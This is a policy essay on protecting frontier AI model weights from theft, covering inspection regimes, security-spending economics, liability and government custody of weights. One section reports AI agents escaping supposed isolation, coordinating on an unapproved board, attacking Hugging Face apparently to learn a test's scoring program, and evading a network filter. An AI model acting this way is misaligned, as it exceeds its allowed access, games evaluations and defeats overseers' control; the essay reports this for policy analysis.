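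Inspectors can also start with the controls a thief would have to beat, such as the cap on outgoing data or the program that stands between staff and the weights, instead of choosing controls at random. Test attackers go further, because they look for one way in, as a thief would. But they may stop looking once they have found a route, and a failed attack proves only that this team didn't succeed in the time it had. A regime needs both inspectors and test attackers, and SAFE-AI has both for its top tier.

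### Who would inspect AI developers

Nobody has set up anything like SAFE-AI yet. The closest equivalent in American law is Illinois's SB 315, which will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor can only check whether the developer follows its own framework, so a company that promised SL2 and delivers it would pass. The audit would still catch a company that promised SL4 and stopped at SL2, which publishing a framework wouldn't reveal by itself.

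At the federal level, audits are voluntary so far. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay these auditors, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to go easy on them. A safety audit also needn't cover the protection of weights.

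That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Four days after Amodei's announcement, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory independent audits. The coalition is right about the law, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and inspections are most likely to find problems at those times.

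OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It also calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can support independent assessments, but it doesn't commit the company to any particular inspector.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a company under federal supervision, distinguishes examining a company from evaluating its model. Examiners matter more for weight security, because an evaluator might spend a month testing whether a model can write malicious software without checking who can copy its weights.

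In the story, a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners moves into the company permanently, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. They read internal test results and records of who reported what to whom, but don't run the company or approve its research. Because they are there every day, they notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two. A resident examiner could likewise notice the same day if a developer moved its weights to a less secure building, while an annual auditor might find out eleven months later.

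*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, with safeguards for each, based on the levels used for nuclear sites and disease laboratories. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies with the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. The proposal limits the examiners to national security and keeps them out of business decisions.

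The proposal is less clear about what an examiner could do if a developer ignored a finding. Its civil penalties for hiding serious risks appear in the part on military AI. Bank and nuclear supervision are plausible precedents, but neither the proposal nor the fictional account offers evidence on how well resident examiners have worked in those fields. Examiners who share an office with a developer's staff for years may also become too friendly to report them, so a regulator would probably have to rotate the examiners.

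The draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (unrelated to RAND's SAFE-AI) would also embed government evaluators. They would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of three current ones. The other two, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

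| Arrangement | Who checks | When | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI, RAND's design | Government inspectors and test attackers | Regularly for Tier 1, yearly audits for Tier 2 | Deadlines, fines, a halt to training |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Fines for breaking the developer's own framework |
| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | External auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty |
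| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Embedded outside evaluators | Continuously | No legal penalty |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Embedded government evaluators | Before internal use or release | A blocked release |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Resident federal examiners | Continuously | Unclear outside military AI |

### Box-ticking and slow rules

Several people interviewed by Mitch and colleagues had doubts about this kind of regime. One security expert warned that companies may treat detailed rules as a checklist and assume they are secure once they have completed it. Others found such rules too rigid for the variety of real sites. A rule requiring a fence, for example, makes little sense for a single chemistry building on an open university campus, where locks would protect it better.

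The usual remedy is to specify the result and let the company choose the method. That makes inspection harder, because the inspector must judge whether a plan is good enough, and competent people can disagree about that. One security manager in the interviews preferred the detailed rules for classified information because they were clear. A mixture of the two approaches looks workable for weights. A regulator can explicitly require hardware security keys and two-person approval, since few developers have a good reason to do without them. But it can't set one limit on outgoing data for every machine, because the right limit depends on what the machine is for.

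The box-ticking objection also applies less to test attacks than to audits, because a team that tries to steal the weights can succeed even if the developer has met every requirement on a checklist.

The complaint that government rules are slow has better support. The chemical guidance is one example, and another is the federal programme that approves cloud services, which fell so far behind that some agencies used services it hadn't certified. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

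Congress can avoid some of this by leaving technical details to the regulator and setting fixed dates for its reviews. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's story, new standards take effect at once and developers have 60 days to revise their frameworks. That could work for software and staff procedures, but not for shielded buildings or new chips, which developers have to order years ahead. A regulator would need to keep those requirements stable while it updated the rest.

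### Too few inspectors, and the risk they bring

HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the health department had 60 investigators, or fewer than one for every 16,000. No plausible increase in staff would have allowed it to visit every organisation regularly. In 2024 the department's inspector general found its audits too narrow to assess how well electronic records were protected.

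Frontier AI is a far smaller field. Putting 12 resident examiners at each of 15 developers would take 180 people. A single travelling team would cost much less, though it could do less. If it spent two weeks a year at each developer, its visits would take 30 weeks, and it would have the rest of the year to write its reports.

Even 180 examiners may be hard to find, since they need to understand AI hardware and hold a security clearance, and developers can pay them more. Americans for Responsible Innovation assumes special hiring and pay rules for the government's model evaluators, and examiners would probably need them too. A regulator could also waste its examiners' time on small models. SAFE-AI's second tier starts at 10²³ operations, about enough to train a model of 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Such a model is far from the frontier, yet its developer would be audited every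 year. Mitch and colleagues offer their thresholds only as an illustration, and for weight security the lower one should be much higher.

Inspectors also give a spy service more people to bribe or deceive. In the earlier example, 20 employees had access to the weights, and the chance of at least one failure was 2% a year. Adding 12 examiners with the same access raises it to 3.2%. Inspection is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by other routes by more than 1.2 percentage points. That seems likely for a developer with serious security faults and doubtful for one that has already fixed them.

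Most of that added risk is avoidable. Examiners can check who has access to the weights without having access themselves, and when they need to run the model, they can use the same restricted program as the researchers. Test attackers can try to steal a decoy file the same size as the weights, so that a successful test doesn't put the real weights on a tester's machine. Their report is also dangerous because it describes an attack that worked, but the developer can keep it on the premises, as with the security plan, so that a break-in at the regulator like the one at CSAT wouldn't expose it.

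What inspectors remember is harder to control. Someone who visits five competing developers in a year will learn technical ideas that would be very valuable to any of them or to a foreign state. Using a separate team for each developer would limit the damage from one leak, but nobody would see enough companies to compare them. A regulator could keep the teams separate and let a few senior people compare their conclusions. It could also restrict where inspectors may work afterwards, much as the SL5 standard does for the staff who look after the weights.

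## How much security developers choose for themselves

Reporting and inspection would be unnecessary if developers already protected their weights as well as the public needs them to. One argument that they do is that weights are a developer's most valuable asset, so it will guard them. According to *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), developers, their lobbyists and some conservatives hold that firms already have strong reasons to act responsibly and don't need onerous rules. Arnold rejects this view. Mitch and colleagues also doubt it, but concede that many frontier developers have the money and expertise to protect themselves without the government's help.

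The reply is that developers bear only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it to break into hospitals, most of the damage falls on the hospitals and their patients. Even the developer's own loss depends on the thief, since a competitor that sells access to a stolen copy takes customers away, while a spy service that runs its copy in secret does not. Self-interest should therefore lead developers to protect weights fairly well against commercial thieves but much less well against states, the thieves governments worry about most.

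Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. Mitch and colleagues found it behind the American rules for nuclear reactors and chemical plants, where an attack could hurt the neighbours more than the owner. (More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site.)

Security also takes time. A developer racing its competitors may think security work will delay its next model, and it has even less reason to invest if it believes the others aren't investing.

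None of this shows how far a developer's security spending falls short. An older paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in the US, criticises a well-known book on cyber war for mentioning "market failure" without explaining it. The same criticism applies to much of the debate about weights. An externality can be large or trivial, and a firm might protect others well enough in protecting itself.

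### A model of security spending

In 2002 the American researchers Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a firm should spend on protecting information. It has four terms. The vulnerability, *v*, is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra. The loss, *L*, is what a breach would cost in dollars. Spending on security is *z*, and *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability of a breach that remains after that spending. The firm's expected net benefit is

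[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The part before the minus sign is the expected loss that the spending prevents. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

Here is an example in which all the inputs are invented. Suppose that the probability of losing a model's weights during its useful life is

*S* = 0.1 / (1 + *z*/$10 million)

With no spending the risk is 10%. The first $10 million halves it to 5%, and halving it again takes another $20 million, because the firm buys the most effective measures first. With this curve, the best amount to spend is

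*z* = $10 million × (√(*L*/$100 million) − 1)

A firm that stands to lose $10 billion should spend $90 million, which leaves a risk of 1%. If society as a whole, including the firm, stands to lose $100 billion, the best amount to spend is about $306 million, which leaves a risk of about 0.3%.

In this example, raising security spending from $90 million to $306 million would cost the firm $216 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $68 million, leaving it $148 million worse off. A careful manager acting for the shareholders would therefore refuse, even though the increase would reduce society's expected loss by $684 million.

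Because spending rises roughly with the square root of the amount at stake, a tenfold difference in that amount produces only about a threefold difference in spending. Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for the kinds of curve they studied, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without extra security, which is $368 million for this firm. Low spending relative to the value of the weights is therefore weak evidence that a developer is neglecting security.

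The result is sensitive to how much security money buys. If halving the risk took $1 billion instead of the $10 million assumed in the curve, the firm should spend nothing extra, because even the first dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. Society would want about $2.2 billion spent. Cheap, effective measures, such as deleting stray copies, resemble the $10 million case. Shielded buildings and custom chips may be closer to the $1 billion case, which would explain why a developer acting on its own might carry out the cheap measures properly but never start on the expensive ones.

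The gap would also vanish if no amount of money could bring the risk below 1%, because the firm and society would then both stop at $90 million. The basic model also ignores that the attacker may react to what the firm does. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the model to cases where protecting one target diverts the attack to another. If a spy service picks the weakest of several similar developers, each developer gains by being slightly harder to rob than the next. That rivalry could raise spending, possibly above the best level for society, since some of the money only moves the theft elsewhere.

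### What a month is worth

The model treats security as a direct expense, but delaying a release to add a safeguard can cost a developer more than the safeguard itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new safeguard would lower the risk of theft from 3% to 1% and postpone a release by a month. With $10 billion at stake, the safeguard is worth $200 million to the firm. If the delay would lose it $500 million because customers would go to a rival, the firm will skip the safeguard. If every rival had to install the same safeguard and accept the same delay, few customers would switch. The delay might then cost the firm only $100 million, so installing the safeguard would be worthwhile.

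Each developer in this example would prefer that all of them install the security measure, but none will install it first. A binding rule solves this problem for the firms it covers, but not for a foreign competitor beyond the law's jurisdiction.

Governments also have to weigh the delay that security causes against the risk of theft. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". The article itself estimates the lead at six and a half months, judging by test scores. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, a one-month delay for security is worth accepting only if the security lowers the probability of theft by more than about 15 percentage points. That is a lot for one model, but a secure building or a better network also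 protects later models. If it protects three in a row, a reduction of about five points for each is enough.

So the race with China gives a government reason to reject safeguards that slow developers for little benefit and to insist on effective ones. It also gives developers an argument that officials listen to. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order creating a 90-day government review of new models. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks telephoned to argue that the review would slow American developers against China (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The voluntary review he set up in June begins at most 30 days before a release. The dispute suggests how much developers dislike losing two months, but it was about reviewing models before release, so it doesn't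 show how much they would give up to protect weights.

### Former staff and Gladstone's report

Mitch and colleagues write that former employees of frontier developers have described them as lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow progress. They cite a March 2024 TIME article that relayed a report by Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises the government.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, gave a more direct account. He later said that he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to it. He may have a grievance, but that does not prove he was wrong about the security. However, the memo dates from 2023, when the company was much smaller.

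Gladstone published another report in April 2025. According to Arnold, it found serious vulnerabilities at every level of model development and concluded that Chinese intelligence could probably already access important intellectual property, including weights. If that is true, developers' own incentives had not produced adequate security by early 2025.

The claim is hedged with "probably", though, and outsiders can't check the evidence behind it. Arnold thinks that Gladstone's relationship with the federal government explains its unusual access to insiders. That access is a strength, but a company that advises officials on AI risks may also gain when officials take those risks more seriously. Some of the report's examples are about dangers other than the theft of weights. One attack, costing under $20,000, could paralyse a data centre but wouldn't steal anything. Another used the power consumed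 by a small model's hardware to work out the model's design, which falls far short of copying a frontier model's weights. The report is useful as a list of possible weaknesses to investigate, but it is much weaker as evidence that anyone has taken a frontier model. It is also out of date, because developers have since added safeguards.

### Losses that developers wanted to prevent

Known security failures provide firmer evidence, although these cases at OpenAI and Google involved know-how rather than weights. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI systems' design, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, as Mint's *AI national security threat*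 reports. That October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who is accused, but not yet convicted, of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room.

Google had plenty of money, experienced security staff and an obvious interest in protecting its designs, but an employee still took thousands of pages. But these cases don't show whether the firms spent too little. In the example above, even the best level of spending for society leaves a 0.3% risk, so some firms will suffer thefts even if they spend that much.

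### What developers have promised and changed

Developers have raised their security without a law requiring it. In May 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its latest Claude model might help somebody develop biological weapons, and it switched on stricter protections, including security for the weights. Google adopted stronger security after deciding that a version of its Gemini model was approaching the point where it could help with damaging cyberattacks. Both companies accepted extra cost because of danger to outsiders, which a firm that cared only about its own property would not have done.

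Days before Anthropic switched on those protections, it narrowed the standard they had to meet. The revised standard no longer covered insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but the change shows that a company's promise is limited when the company can rewrite it. The company also decides whether it has met its own standard, so outsiders would rarely know if it had failed to.

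The promises also don't set a common standard. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different security standards and used different thresholds for adding protection. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "preposterously ridiculous". A company that believes this has little reason to spend money on preventing one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* criticizes companies more broadly for deciding for themselves how much protection is enough and too often putting profit first. It is a political document and doesn't measure how often that happens.

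Developers' spending would be a better test than their promises, but they don't seem to publish separate figures for protecting weights. A total security budget would be hard to interpret because it also covers customer privacy and office security.

There is slightly more information about staffing. As well as hiring outside auditors, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to form internal teams by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Like the auditors, these teams are meant to monitor the safety of the models and might never look at the weight files. The announcement gave no headcount or budget.

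### When the developers' own agents got out

The accord's controls are supposed to stop models from accessing outside systems in unexpected ways, because models did so repeatedly in 2026. In July, many AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that investigated, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

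The developers wrongly believed these systems were cut off. This is worrying for weight security because a thief who had got into the same machines might have used the same gaps to send data out. OpenAI's agents also kept communicating, and nobody stopped them, which suggests the company's monitoring was poor at the time.

Still, none of these reports describes a theft of weights. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked. Developers may also keep their weights behind stronger barriers than the ones around their test machines. A large file is also far harder to get out than a short question. A hidden channel carrying one kilobyte per second would need about 32 years to send a terabyte.

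OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is some evidence that firms correct themselves. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, even though a pause sets a developer back against its competitors. But the incident was public, which put pressure on OpenAI to act. A developer wouldn't face that pressure over a theft of weights that customers and journalists never heard about.

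### Making the firm's stake larger

A government that thinks developers spend too little on security can raise the cost of a theft to them, most directly through liability. If a court made the firm in the example pay for all the harm it failed to prevent, the firm would have $100 billion at stake and would choose to spend $306 million on security, without any official telling it which security measures to buy.

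In practice a developer would expect to pay much less than the harm its stolen model causes. It can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Victims would also have to discover that the model had hurt them, trace it to the developer and show that the developer's security was unreasonably poor. A spy service that stole the model would not give them that evidence. Farrow and Szanton use court cases to estimate how much of the harm to outsiders firms must legally bear after ordinary data breaches, where customers at least know whose database leaked.

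Insurance can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to protect its weights. An insurer may audit a firm's security before selling it a policy, and can charge less to firms with better protection. A flat-priced policy weakens the incentive, because the firm pays the same premium however careless it is and loses less in a theft. Known thefts of weights are so few that an insurer would have trouble setting the right price. Insurance also doesn't cover outsiders' losses unless the firm is liable for them, and a country has no claim when a rival uses stolen weights to catch up in AI.

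The table applies the curve from the earlier example to these cases.

| What the firm expects to lose in a theft | Spending it chooses | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion: its own loss, half covered by flat-price insurance | $61 million | 1.4% |
| $10 billion: its own loss, uninsured | $90 million | 1.0% |
| $19 billion: its own loss, plus a one-in-ten chance of paying $90 billion to outsiders | $128 million | 0.7% |
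| $30 billion: full liability, for a firm worth no more than that | $163 million | 0.6% |
| $100 billion: all the harm | $306 million | 0.3% |

Under liability rules, even a one-in-ten chance of paying removes about two-fifths of the gap between the risk a firm chooses and the risk society would choose. Some groups want Congress to write such rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, mention a plan from Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, that includes AI liability and mandatory incident reports.

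Courts would also need some idea of what counts as reasonable security for weights, and the White House accord could supply part of it. Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. A developer that omits precautions all its rivals take may find that hard to defend in court. If its rivals all do too little, however, the same comparison would excuse the developer for doing too little as well.

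### Paying for security or requiring it

The government can also refuse to buy AI from developers without approved security. The firm in the example is $148 million worse off if it spends what society would want, so it will accept this condition if federal business brings in more profit than that. A developer with few federal customers will decline, and so will others if the requirements are too strict. Mitch and colleagues expect medium security and medium compliance from this option. It is still the easiest one to start with, because it needs no new law and burdens only developers who want the contracts.

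A binding standard for every frontier developer covers firms that would otherwise stay out. Mitch and colleagues observe that common requirements make firms more willing to invest if they trust that their competitors face the same ones. This is the same problem as the month's delay, and liability and procurement address it less well because they leave each firm to decide how much delay to accept. However, a standard requires officials to decide how much security is enough, and audits in other industries have shown how outdated such decisions can become.

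The June 2026 federal order, however, states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The new Congress may take a different view, since Democrats won both houses in November. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

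### Whose job it is

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of American frontier developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to them as a private business decision. The externality argument supports them on the main point, because a firm making a sensible business decision counts only its own share of the harm. The more harm falls on others, the worse that decision will be for them.

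Besides lacking money, developers don't have the government's tools or legal powers for dealing with foreign states, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. A developer willing to spend $306 million still can't buy an intelligence agency's knowledge of which spies are targeting it. The article therefore proposes classified warnings, official guidance and a single federal agency to support the industry, none of which requires a mandatory standard.

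*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that AI companies have called on Trump to confront the risks of industrial espionage and simplify their dealings with national security agencies. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* goes further, saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. A company can sincerely believe this and still prefer rules that suit it, so officials should judge each proposal by what it would require the company to do.

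The most serious objection to a mandatory standard is that it would burden small companies the most. A fixed cost of $306 million is 1.5% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year and 31% for one that takes in $1 billion. The smaller firm might stop developing frontier models, which would leave the large ones with less competition. To avoid this, Arnold proposes matching the rules to the danger of the model, so that most AI development would be unregulated and only high-risk models would need the strictest security.

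Grading security requirements by a model's danger works better than grading them by the developer's size. Suppose that four large developers each reduce their risk of theft to 0.3%, while a fifth, exempt because it is small, stays at 10%. If all five have equally capable models, the chance that a thief gets at least one is about 11%. It would be 5% if all five simply chose a 1% risk for themselves. A spy service would target a small company with a frontier model, so exempting that company could cancel the benefit of the whole rule. Helping it pay for security would be better. Arnold suggests treating security spending as a joint investment by the government and the developer.

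Public funding would also address part of the worry about foreign competition. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow American developers while Chinese ones work under looser rules. The money can pay for a guarded building, but developers would still lose months waiting for it. How serious the problem is depends on which measures a rule requires, and nobody has good figures for the expensive ones. *After Mythos*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, proposes that federal agencies and the industry run a small pilot, in which they would serve a model to users under advanced security and record what the security costs and whether it works.

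## Why a government copy of the weights could add risk

A government can demand a copy of the weights to test the model, guard it or keep it running if the company fails. The developer normally keeps its own copy, so a thief can then steal the weights from either place. The government can instead pay for a guarded building and leave the weights with the developer.

### Four kinds of custody

In the lightest arrangement, an agency obtains a copy of the weights on request, tests the model and, ideally, deletes the file. In escrow, the developer deposits a copy that the agency may use only after an agreed event, such as the developer's bankruptcy.

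A government can also run the model at one of its own sites. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network, as a shared resource for the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Running a model requires its weights, so there was presumably a copy at Los Alamos while OpenAI continued to serve its customers from its own.

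In the most extreme arrangement, the state runs the AI project itself and holds the only copies.

| Form of custody | Who has the weights | What the government can do with them | How long its copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on request | Developer and agency | Test and fine-tune the model | Weeks, if the agency deletes it |
| Escrow | Developer and agency | Nothing until the agreed event | Years, with regular replacements |
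| State facility | Usually both | Use the model for its own work | As long as the work lasts |
| State-run project | Government only | Anything | Permanently |

Only a state-run project reliably takes the developer's copy away. The other arrangements usually add one.

### A bill that demands the weights

S. 2938, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand copies of model weights. The department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On request, a developer would have to supply whatever the programme needed, which could include the weights, code, training data and architecture details. A developer that refused couldn't deploy its model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

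That package would be worth more to a thief than the weights alone, since it would include the architecture and the training methods.

The bill sets no rules for storing any of this, including who may have access, what security level the store must reach and when officials must delete files. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill doesn't cover what would happen to the files then. The department's general computer-security rules would still apply, and the bill calls for classified testing, so officials would probably not treat the weights carelessly. But the bill itself wouldn't prevent weights from moving from a developer at SL4 to a government network at SL2. It also calls for independent third-party assessments where feasible, which could leave contractors with more copies.

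Supporters of the bill have focused on what officials would learn. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute that fears superintelligent AI, supports the bill because the government would receive essentially all information about a model before the public could use it. It also calls for disclosure before training begins and before a company uses a model internally. This would warn officials earlier, but the department might then also hold unreleased models, which thieves want most. The post doesn't discuss how the department would guard them.

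Most critics object to the bill for reasons that don't depend on whether someone could break into the department's store of weights. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that developers would spend time on compliance that they could spend on staying ahead. It quotes Dean Ball, who calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball and Ramakrishnan have proposed regulating companies instead of models.

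Coyle (2025), in *S 2938 Introduced*, comes closer to the problem of theft. Coyle, who writes about chemical plant security, notes that the bill doesn't limit the department from sharing what it receives or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. He probably overstates the risk from public requests, since that act already exempts trade secrets and classified material. Sharing between agencies is a more realistic danger because each recipient could have its own copy. Coyle also notes that the bill provides no new money, so the department would have to pay for secure storage from its existing budget.

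The bill has gained some support but made little progress. Senator Blackburn, who sits on the committee considering it, became a cosponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). After swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites, the senators wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Johnson signalled that the House wouldn't act on AI before the election. Wider talks between the parties had also stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). By then Hawley was promoting a separate bill on liability for AI agents (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

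No vote on S. 2938 seems to have followed, and the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues say Blumenthal's party will then hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44. Most legislation needs 60 votes there, so a new version would still need at least four Republican votes.

### What one more copy does

To reach the agency, the weights have to leave systems that the developer built to keep them in. A terabyte takes 93 days to send through a link capped at 1 megabit per second. If the Energy Department counted each of those days as a violation, the fines under S. 2938 would come to at least $93 million. The developer would have to make an exception to its own cap, perhaps by copying the weights to an encrypted drive and sending it by courier, and would do so 52 times a year if it deposited a new version every week. A thief who bribed somebody involved, or forged a request from the department,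 could use the same exception.

More people also get access. In the earlier example, 20 employees with a 0.1% yearly risk each gave a 2% chance of at least one failure a year. If 30 officials with the same individual risk also get access, that chance rises to 4.9%. The agency's building, software and suppliers add risks of their own.

Suppose that a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 3% chance of stealing them from the agency. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the agency is the safer of the two. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither copy is stolen in a year is 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.15%. The chance of a theft is therefore 7.85%, up from 5% before the agency had a copy.

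Custody could make up for this if it also made the developer safer, for example because the agency insisted on better locks before it would deal with the company. To break even, the developer's own risk, *d*, has to satisfy

(1 − *d*) × 0.97 = 0.95

which gives a *d* of about 2.1%. Custody would have to remove nearly three-fifths of the developer's risk just to leave the model as exposed as it was. And if the government can bring about that improvement without taking a copy, the total risk is 2.1% instead of 5%.

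If the agency's copy replaces the developer's, only one copy is left to steal, and the risk falls to 3%.

### Five models in one vault

An agency that collects weights from one developer will probably collect them from several. Suppose five developers each face a 5% risk of theft, and the agency keeps copies of all five models in one vault, with a 3% chance that a thief steals them all.

| Arrangement | At least one model stolen | All five stolen |
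|---|---|---|
| Five developers, no vault | 22.6% | 3 in 10 million |
| Five developers and one shared vault | 24.9% | 3% |
| Five developers and five separate vaults | 33.6% | 3 in a million |
| One shared vault, no copies elsewhere | 3% | 3% |

In this example, the shared vault barely changes the chance of losing at least one model, because the developers already lose one fairly often. But it raises the chance of losing all five in a year about 100,000-fold. Separate vaults avoid most of that increase, but the agency then has five places to guard, and someone is more likely to break into at least one of them.

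The 100,000-fold figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends heavily on the developers' risks being independent. The developers buy many of the same chips and use much of the same software. Suppose that 1 percentage point of each developer's 5% comes from a flaw they all share, which would expose all five together. The chance of losing everything is then about 1% without a vault and about 4% with one, which is still a large increase but far smaller than 100,000-fold.

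The risk also depends on how much worse it is to lose five models than one. If all five are about equally capable, a foreign developer that has stolen one gains much less from the other four, although it would learn something from comparing them. The shared vault is most damaging when one model is clearly ahead and its developer guards it far better than the others guard theirs, because a thief who couldn't get into that company might get into the vault.

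A vault that holds more models also attracts more capable attackers. If a leading state used one of its few billion-dollar operations on a vault with five models, the operation would cost $200 million per model. The agency's risk may therefore rise above 3% once the vault is full.

An agency can pool models with other sensitive assets. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns about putting commercial AI development beside sensitive work at the national laboratories. An intruder who came for a company's model could also pick up intelligence about nuclear-related capabilities. A spy already watching a weapons laboratory could likewise find frontier models there.

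### Where the sums can go wrong

For a single model, the combined risk hardly depends on whether the two thefts are independent. If they never happened in the same year, the risk would be 8%. If the same corrupt supplier let a thief into both the developer and the agency, the thefts would overlap and the risk would fall below the 7.85% for independent thefts. It could fall to 5% but no further, because the developer's copy would be as exposed as before. An extra copy therefore cannot reduce the risk by itself, whatever the correlation.

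How long the agency keeps its copy matters much more. The 3% risk was for a whole year. If an agency needs a model for two weeks of tests and the risk is spread evenly over the year, its copy adds only about 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 5.1%. That is a small increase in risk for a useful test, but it depends on the agency deleting the file and any backups, which S. 2938 doesn't require.

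The attractive 3% case assumes that the developer can give up its copy. A developer that sells access to a model online can do so only if the government facility serves the customers. The facility would then need the fast connections that make a popular service hard to protect, so the agency's risk would be higher than that of a sealed vault. Sole government custody is more practical for a model with no customers, such as an internal version that refuses no requests. Even then, the company's researchers would have to travel to the government facility or work through a restricted connection.

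A copy that the developer replaces every quarter is about six weeks out of date on average, but it is still worth stealing. If China is six and a half months behind, as 80,000 Hours estimated, stealing a model that old would still eliminate roughly three-quarters of the American lead. Deleting old deposits is sensible but does not protect the newest one.

### The argument over encryption keys

Computer scientists have had much of this argument before, about encryption keys, the short secret numbers that unlock messages or files. In the 1990s the American government proposed the Clipper Chip, part of a scheme called key escrow, in which a trusted third party would keep copies of people's keys and give them to the police when the law allowed. The government eventually abandoned the scheme. In 2015, after the FBI's director and the British prime minister had again asked for access to encrypted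 data, 15 specialists, many of whom had studied key escrow together in 1997, replied in a paper.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues wrote in *Keys under doormats* (2015) that the stored keys had to be extremely secret and permanently available for the police to get quick access. The keyholder might employ somebody dishonest or fail to keep out hackers. Anyone who stole the keys could read whatever the police could read.

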